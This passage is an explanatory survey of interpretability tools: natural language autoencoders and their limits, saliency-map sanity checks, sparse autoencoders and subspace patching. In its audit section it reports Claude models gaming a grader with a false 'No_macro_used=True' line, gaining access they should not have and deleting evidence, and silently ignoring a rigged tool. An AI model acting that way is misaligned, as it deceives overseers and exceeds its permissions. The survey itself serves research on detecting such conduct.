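Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word. The developers therefore began with a "warm start". They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text leading up to each activation and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer then learned to produce Opus's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Opus had no access to the activations, so the verbalizer learned from Opus's guesses about what the model was doing.

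In the main stage of training, the verbalizer's reward for a description is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

In the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from these descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in the warm start. Without the warm start, the text in some early runs became garbled even while reconstruction improved.

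Developers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E means the average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than if it ignored the text and always gave the average activation. If the error is 0.50 when always giving the average and 0.15 when using the descriptions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for finished NLAs. The formula compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the text is true, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

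NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Each description is around 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. Most users therefore have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

### False sentences that rebuild the activation

An invented example shows that explanations can be very inaccurate even when activations can be reconstructed well from them. Suppose a tiny model has only three activations, all equally common, and we know what the model is doing in each case.

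| Activation | What the model is doing | Verbalizer's description | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Adding two numbers | "The user is angry." | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Choosing a rhyme | "The text is about Norway." | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | Refusing a request | "The model is counting commas." | (−1, 0) |

Every description is false, but each one goes with only one activation, so the reconstructor can learn the pairs and make no errors. The FVE is therefore 1, and true descriptions couldn't score higher. If the verbalizer instead wrote "The model is processing text" every time, the description would always be true, but the reconstructor could only output the average activation, so the FVE would be 0.

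A complete code like this is unlikely in practice, because the verbalizer uses words normally after the warm start and the penalty discourages it from drifting. The results on how closely real descriptions follow the activation are mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely. But it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, since a false description such as "The text is about Norway" would still identify the same activation after being translated into French.

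In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found better evidence that the words track something in the activation. They did arithmetic on activations for single words, such as "king − man + woman", and gave the results to the four NLAs that Anthropic had released. At the most informative position, between 80% and 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word (here "queen"), and the subtracted word almost never appeared. These results would not occur if the descriptions were an arbitrary code.

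However, *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) compared NLAs with different warm starts. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that these NLAs reached similar reconstruction accuracy even though their explanations differed in plausibility. We would expect this if the reconstruction score does little to constrain what the explanations claim.

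Šekrst and Geld use an imagined description to illustrate their distinction between identifying an activation and explaining what it does. The description lists words that occur with the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. An experimenter could tell these versions apart by altering the activation and watching the model's behaviour.

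The argument leaves open how often the explanations are actually wrong, which is a matter for experiments.

### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof either. They advise users to read NLA descriptions for broad themes, give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and check important findings with another method.

To support this advice, they ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim against the text. Broad claims were correct more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims that also appeared at nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

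They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to check individual claims. Deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that claims help the reconstruction by being close to the subject, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be close.

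These experiments tested only claims about the input text, which a user can check by reading the text. They don't show whether the same rules of thumb work for claims about what the model is planning or why. Repetition could be especially misleading for those claims, since a verbalizer that tends to describe models as suspicious or deceptive might do so at every token.

### Editing the text and steering the model

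A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that Opus 4.6 had chosen its rhyme before writing the second line.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference, Δ. Then they added it to the model's real activation:

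new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets how hard to push. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd endings such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This result could simply mean that adding anything to do with mice makes the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference in activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change in activation.

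Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the change acted much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The model could respond to that whether the original activation was a belief, a representation of the task or just a tendency towards even answers. The weaker reading seems safer. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the model accordingly, which is useful but doesn't confirm everything in the original description. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

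### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for problems in its models before releasing them. The most convincing case involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would eventually use and almost never mentioned others.

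The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some of the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. The NLA's descriptions didn't have to be right about the model's thinking to be useful, because they led to a guess that the researchers could check against the data.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the output, supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take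 this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They may be right, but the second method tested only where the answer came from, so it can't confirm that the model had no plan to deceive.

The descriptions are harder to check when they concern motives. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that forbade macros and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe another case, in which an early version of the same model gained access it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. The misleading code and deleted evidence would worry an auditor even without an NLA. The technique added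 more for Claude Opus 4.8, where researchers used it to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor the output.

Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, gives rates of 26% for a set of coding problems, 16% for a test of destructive behaviour and under 1% for real conversations. In the destructive-behaviour test, the model never said that it was being tested.

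The 26% figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, so it does not measure the share of problems on which the model knew it was in a test. If each of 50 descriptions had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of responses would count as aware by accident (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The method can also miss real cases. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the model mentioned being in a test more often than the NLA detected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is best used for comparing sets of conversations.

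They checked the comparisons in several ways. The measure was higher on most tests than in real use, it rose and fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and it tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that the results would be the same if the model had only registered exam-like formatting. They add that the advice to check findings by another method is least useful for hidden motives, because nobody knows what hidden motives a released model really has. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a hidden motive. When Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, automated auditors found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without the NLA.

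### Better reconstruction and more invention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that as their NLAs trained, the rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed about the same and the writing got worse. The rate of false claims should have fallen if reconstruction were a good substitute for truth. The descriptions did become more useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one set of questions for Opus 4.6).

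Lek and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern when they trained NLAs for three smaller open models. A language model judged the descriptions by answering questions using only the description, comparing each claim with the source text, and counting faults in the writing. As the FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful, but unsupported claims and writing faults also increased. The correlation between the FVE and a combined index of these two problems was 0.78 to 0.96. High correlations are expected here, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. Still, the results give no sign that better reconstruction leads to fewer false claims.

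The same judge examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Using only the description, it picked the true continuation of a text out of ten options at least 96% of the time. But the text contradicted or didn't support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and then other invented names. A reader would correctly learn that the text was giving someone's real name, but would get the name wrong. These percentages cover claims about the text, so they don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what the model is doing.

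Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and has length 1. A true description, "horizontal", rules out up and down. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no good single guess. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2 × ‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error is 2 in both cases and the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and informative description.

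Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version and the description. If the noisy version could have come from either "right" or "up", the description "horizontal" identifies it as "right" and earns a reward. The table compares the two kinds of NLA. Its last two columns show how well the judge could tell from the description whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

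| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Predicting behaviour, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims for every model, but it predicted behaviour somewhat less well for two of them. Most of its claims were still unsupported, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't measure whether claims are true.

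### Which abilities improve, and what rewarding true claims does

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs for a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks closer to auditing. In one, the NLA had to reveal something about the author of a text, such as their native language. In another, the target model was given thirty multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. A judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Other tasks involved a secret word the model had learned to hide, a concept the researchers had added to its activations, and the method the model used to solve a maths problem without writing out the steps.

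Scores on every task rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500, they had moved in different directions:

- The NLA kept getting better at revealing the secret word and the added concept for most of the training.
- It stopped improving at showing whether the mark had misled the model and at revealing a blog author's age.
- It got worse at describing the maths method and at revealing when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving.

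Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about some of these things. That would fit a finding they cite from Karvonen and colleagues, that NLAs did not help predict whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour. In the cases that got worse, the activations may contain the information, but it may contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with details that contribute more. A developer who kept the version with the highest FVE could therefore get a worse tool for some audits.

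An NLA may also be unnecessary for questions such as inferring facts about a text's author, if an engineer can ask a stronger model instead. Qwen3-8B usually guessed these facts better from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself, which suggests that its activations contained information it could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either.

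The researchers also tried rewarding true claims directly. A language model checked each description's claims against the text and several possible continuations, then gave the description a score that counted towards the verbalizer's reward. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrote about Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA rewarded for accuracy wrote about an "academic event or presentation" that probably took place at a university, a description that is hard to get wrong but gives an auditor very little information.

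Using the accuracy reward for only the last 50 rounds worked better. Claims about the text became much more accurate, and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer (3.6 on the judge's scale, up from 3.2). The only clear loss was that the NLA became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. This is worrying because an auditor may be looking for exactly the sort of thing that the text doesn't mention.

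The instructions to the judge also limit what this training can achieve. Claims about the model's inner state neither raise nor lower the score, because the judge can't check them. Training may therefore make the NLA much more reliable about the text without making it any more reliable about the model's motives. Someone who checks a few claims about the text, finds them correct and then believes the claim about deception would be trusting a kind of claim that the training never corrected.

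Šekrst and Geld propose changes to the display that would help with this. The tool would show claims that identify the activation in one field and claims about its purpose in another, marking the second kind as hypotheses until someone has tested them by altering the activation. It would also show how often the NLA's checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the others. Nobody can be sure that it is a minimum, but it would give readers a number to weigh against the fluent text. The tool could also partly test a hypothesis itself by rewriting the claim, measuring whether the rebuilt activation changes and, if it does, using the difference to steer the model. If the rebuilt activation didn't change, the claim would stay marked as unverified.

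## Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

If an explanation stays the same when a tester replaces the model with one that has learned nothing, it can't be about what the model learned. The tester can run this check without knowing the true explanation.

This check is needed because a picture can look like a plausible explanation without depending on the model. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool, marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps for an image classifier called Inception v3. Given a photograph of a bird, both draw the bird's outline, which is what people expect a classifier to use.

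### Scrambling the parameters

Adebayo and colleagues first tested whether saliency maps depend on the network's parameters:

1. They made a saliency map for a photograph using the trained network.
2. They replaced the parameters of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made a new map.
3. They did the same to the next layer down, and so on until the whole network was random. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps.
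4. They compared each new map with the original.

One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with the scores as they were and again after dropping the minus signs. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on pictures of clothes and handwritten digits.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
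|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much a tiny change in the pixel changes the output | Passed |
| GradCAM | By how much its region, as seen by the last convolutional layer, supports the label | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but discards negative values while working back through the layers | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | By multiplying the GradCAM and guided backpropagation scores | Failed |
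| Gradient × input | By multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | By averaging gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplying by the pixel's difference from blank | Mixed |

The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every layer was randomized. In the maps from the two mixed methods, the signs became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the randomization began, but the bird was still visible many steps later.

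The multiplication explains this. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 9. Multiplying them by random gradients of similar size leaves the first two scores at 0 and probably makes the last the largest. The map therefore resembles the photograph even if the gradients are meaningless.

### Shuffling the labels

The second test changes what the network learns. Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the new labels. It could do this only by memorising them, so it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

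An explanation that stays the same when the labels are randomized can't be about the relationship between pictures and labels. In the paper's example, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations didn't change, they had never shown what connects a scan to its diagnosis.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. The digit also stayed visible in the integrated gradients maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

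### Objections to the saliency results

This work first appeared as a shorter paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to it with a defense of integrated gradients, which they had helped to develop. They argued that the method seemed to fail only because of how the researchers had compared the maps.

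About 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black image as the blank, integrated gradients always gives those pixels a score of 0, for any network. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation even if their other scores are unrelated (about 0.98 by the usual formula).

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and random networks fell to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the same picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers would give. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. They did not claim that the method was trustworthy, and they tested only one method on one set of pictures.

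Adebayo and colleagues responded in their longer paper by reporting results with and without the scores' signs, and the two sides' numbers largely agree. But a heat map that shows only the strength of each score still hides the part that depends on the network. A developer should therefore run the test on the display that users will see, since one that shows positive and negative scores in different colours may pass where a single-colour version fails.

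The choice of pictures also affects the test's result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes pictures that each contained a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network had to name, and these maps looked different from the ones it produced for a random network. When a photograph has one obvious object, a good map and a meaningless one may look too similar to tell apart.

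Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a more basic objection, which is that random noise passes the test easily. One common measure compares two maps patch by patch, and part of its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the scores are unrelated, σ_AB is 0 and the measure is close to 0, which counts as a large change and therefore a good result. A method that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get an excellent score. So the test favours methods with noisy maps, and gradients are noisy.

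Binder and colleagues also point out that scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the water in a picture of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map will leave the water blank both before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry the signal around a layer. When the researchers scrambled a layer in one such network, its outputs stayed clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

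These arguments mostly concern partial scrambling. They don't justify relying on a map that looks the same after every layer has become random, as Adebayo and colleagues found for guided backpropagation. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted parts of pictures and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients. It may describe the network better than the scrambling test suggests. It's also possible that blurring an object's outline hurts any classifier, in which case a map of edges would do well without depending on the network.

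### What passing proves

Passing the test shows only that a method's output changes when the tester changes something. A method that outputs random noise passes because its output changes on every run. A method that highlighted the least important pixels would also pass, since those pixels differ between a trained network and a random one. Running a method twice on the same network detects noise, but not a method that is consistently wrong.

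Failing the test is more informative than passing it, though the result applies only to the display, comparison and inputs tested. A developer who finds that a heat map barely changes when the model is scrambled knows not to use that heat map to debug that model. The heat map may still show where the objects in a picture are.

Anyone using these tests also has to assume that nobody is trying to deceive them. Whoever trains a model can make its explanations look innocent. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues to illustrate this possibility.

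### Autoencoders on untrained language models

The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into labelled features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters.

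For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 features. It then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were ones the feature responded to. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is unfortunate because people most want to inspect large models.

Most of these labels were probably accurate. Even in a random network, the same word goes in as the same list of numbers each time, and the network's random weights turn those numbers into similar activations. An autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "the", and the label "the" is correct, but an engineer can't learn anything from it about what training did. In a control experiment that supports this account, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, and the labels did little better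 than chance.

The researchers did find a difference by measuring how widely each feature's responses were spread over different words. If p is the share of a feature's total response that goes to one word, the spread (called entropy) is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

summed over all the words. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random models it stayed low. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also compared features from the trained and random versions of the smallest Pythia model and found only small similarities.

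So autoencoders do find something in trained models that isn't in random ones, but the usual score doesn't measure it. Entropy isn't a complete replacement for that score, because the control with new random numbers for every word had high entropy throughout even though its features were meaningless.

The paper on dead salmons proposes a comparison with randomised networks, which can serve as a proper statistical test. Suppose an engineer scores an explanation of the trained model and repeats the whole analysis on 19 randomised copies. If training made no difference to the score, the trained model would rank first only 1 time in 20. Ranking first is therefore decent evidence that training affects the score, although the 19 extra analyses may be too expensive for a large model.

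### Autoencoders with random parts

A tester can also keep the trained model and make part of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations so that they would know the right answer. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real models.

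Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common, whereas an engineer looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would want the rarer ones. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, so these percentages may not apply to real models.

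On real activations, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first had random, fixed feature directions. In the second, the part that determines when each feature responds was random and fixed. The third, called "soft-frozen", started with random directions that could move only a limited distance.

The table gives scores for rebuilding activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and for editing facts. A good edit changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The two rows come from different autoencoder designs, and the ranges cover different numbers of active features.

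| | Ordinary | Soft-frozen | Random directions | Random responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 to 0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but on these two measures only the soft-frozen baseline does. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this limit by combining 0.8 parts of the starting direction with 0.6 parts of a new one at right angles to it, so its similarity to the new direction can reach 0.6. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore learn a great deal, and its good scores are weak evidence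 that learning doesn't matter.

The fully random kinds are a fairer baseline. They did clearly worse at rebuilding and editing, but not at a third test, which measures how well one feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. In one comparison on that test, random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary autoencoder. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. An engineer who finds a "deception" feature by searching an autoencoder should run the same search on random directions and compare how well the best matches do.

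The opposite check is to change something that shouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting numbers. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both versions. The rest might still be useful, but a feature that appears only with certain starting numbers is a poor candidate for one of the model's own concepts. Repeating the training would at least show an engineer which features recur.

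### Two pipelines that failed their controls

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) describe trying to find out how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They tried two popular ways of explaining language models, and both failed.

The researchers started with attention maps. If the model gives "dog" a lot of weight while processing "Labradoodle", that doesn't necessarily show that it has connected the two, because by the middle layers the activation at a word's position has mixed with information from other words and no longer closely resembles the original word. The maps also still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the words' representations or added noise. They report both results without numbers, so the size of the effects is unclear.

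The other pipeline predicts a word's properties from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model. The properties come from lists compiled by psychologists. If the predictions are good, researchers often conclude that the embedding contains knowledge of these properties. Abdelhalim and colleagues tested this inference by shuffling the properties among the words, which leaves nothing meaningful to predict. They also used the properties to predict themselves, to estimate the highest score the method could reach on each list.

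| Property list | True properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Highest possible when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 541 words | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 4,436 words | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 535 words, rated on scales | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Abdelhalim and colleagues write that the shuffled properties scored nearly as well as the true ones, but in their own figures the shuffled scores are 33% to 41% of the true scores. The embeddings do seem to contain information about the properties. But meaningless properties can still score 0.30 where many people would expect 0, so anyone using this method should report how far a score is above the shuffled one.

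They also replaced each word's true category with a random one, so that "dog" might be labelled a tool, and the score on the first list fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They take this as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they left all the other properties unchanged, and categories may make up too little of the list to affect the total much.

### Comparing descriptions with the text alone

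Descriptions of activations need another baseline, because the text the model was reading may already contain the answer. If a description says that the user is a nervous beginner, a good reader might have concluded the same from the user's message. The tester can give a second language model only the text and ask it the same questions. If it answers them as well as someone who has the description, the description's success is no evidence that it contains anything from inside the model.

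The second model has to be good at reading the text, or the comparison will make the tool look better than it is. This would have happened in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments if they had compared the descriptions only with Qwen3-8B's own reading of the text. Their secret-word task avoids the problem because the word isn't in the text.

A stricter version keeps the text the same and changes the model. An engineer could train two copies of a model with different secret words, run both on the same passage, and compare descriptions of their activations. Any consistent difference between the descriptions must come from the models.

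### Reading a neuron with different data

People often label a neuron or feature by looking at the passages where it responds most strongly, so the label can depend on which passages they search. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the same neuron could get conflicting interpretations from different datasets. This is probably because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

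Suppose a neuron responds to song lyrics with a strength of 9 and to dates with a strength of 6. In a collection of news reports, the top passages will all contain dates. In a collection that includes lyrics, the top passages will be lyrics instead. Someone who has seen only one collection will find its label convincing, but neither label covers everything the neuron responds to. An engineer can detect this with little effort by repeating the labelling on a second dataset and by looking at passages with moderate responses as well as the strongest.

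Lee and colleagues give an example in which two labels for a neuron fit the data equally well. The neuron makes a translation model choose the masculine "el" for a doctor in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". Only the first would be evidence of bias. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses can settle the question, unlike more data of the same kind.

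They also cite a feature linked to refusing requests that was found using chat conversations and did not carry over to ordinary web text. An auditor should therefore label features on the kind of text the model will handle in use.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Changing an activation and watching the output gives stronger evidence than reading passages, but researchers disagree about how much it proves. In activation patching, an engineer runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component. The engineer then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

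Subspace patching replaces only part of the activation, usually its component along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and h_A and h_B are the activations for the two prompts, the patched activation is

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) × v

where v·h measures how far h extends along v. Software can search for the direction that changes the output as intended. When it finds one, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the fact along that direction.

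Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network that copies its input, x, to show how this conclusion can be wrong. The network turns x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output always equals the third.

An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second activation into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third number, adds (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the correct output for an input of 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third number, the only one the network normally uses. It does so because the difference in the first number makes the second number nonzero.

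Makelov and colleagues argue that this happens in real models. GPT-2, an early language model, can fill in "Mary" as the recipient when a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John handed over some milk. They found a direction in one of its layers that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. To test such a direction, they remove the part of it that has no effect on later layers and patch along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, they call the original result an illusion.

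In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the method for finding such directions, reject both the word "illusion" and the test for it. They apply the test to the third number in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine direction. Patching it changes the output from 1 to 5, but when they remove the part that has no effect downstream, the output reaches only 1.8, so the test classifies this direction as an illusion too.

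The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, slightly better than for the genuine one. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov's code stretches the remaining direction back to length 1, which they say makes the apparent illusion larger. In the tiny network, the stretching makes it smaller, because the output becomes 5 for both directions and both pass. The test fails to tell the two directions apart here with or without the stretching, which supports Wu and colleagues' main point.

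Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. If a patch lowers that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, this counts as a reduction of about 50%, yet the model still gives the same answer. Wu and colleagues instead counted a patch as successful only if it changed the answer as intended. Patching the disputed kind of layer succeeded 4% of the time, while patching the running total that all the layers add to succeeded 70% of the time.

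In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would swap one pair of facts, then tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction found this way may only be fitted to that pair. A direction that also worked on pairs left out of the search would be much better evidence.

Both groups find the names' positions in the running total and very little in the disputed layers, and neither thinks researchers should give up subspace patching. They disagree partly about what to call a direction that can change the output but that the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues consider such a direction a fact about the network worth discovering. That is reasonable for someone who wants to control the model, but the direction would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the model reached its answer.

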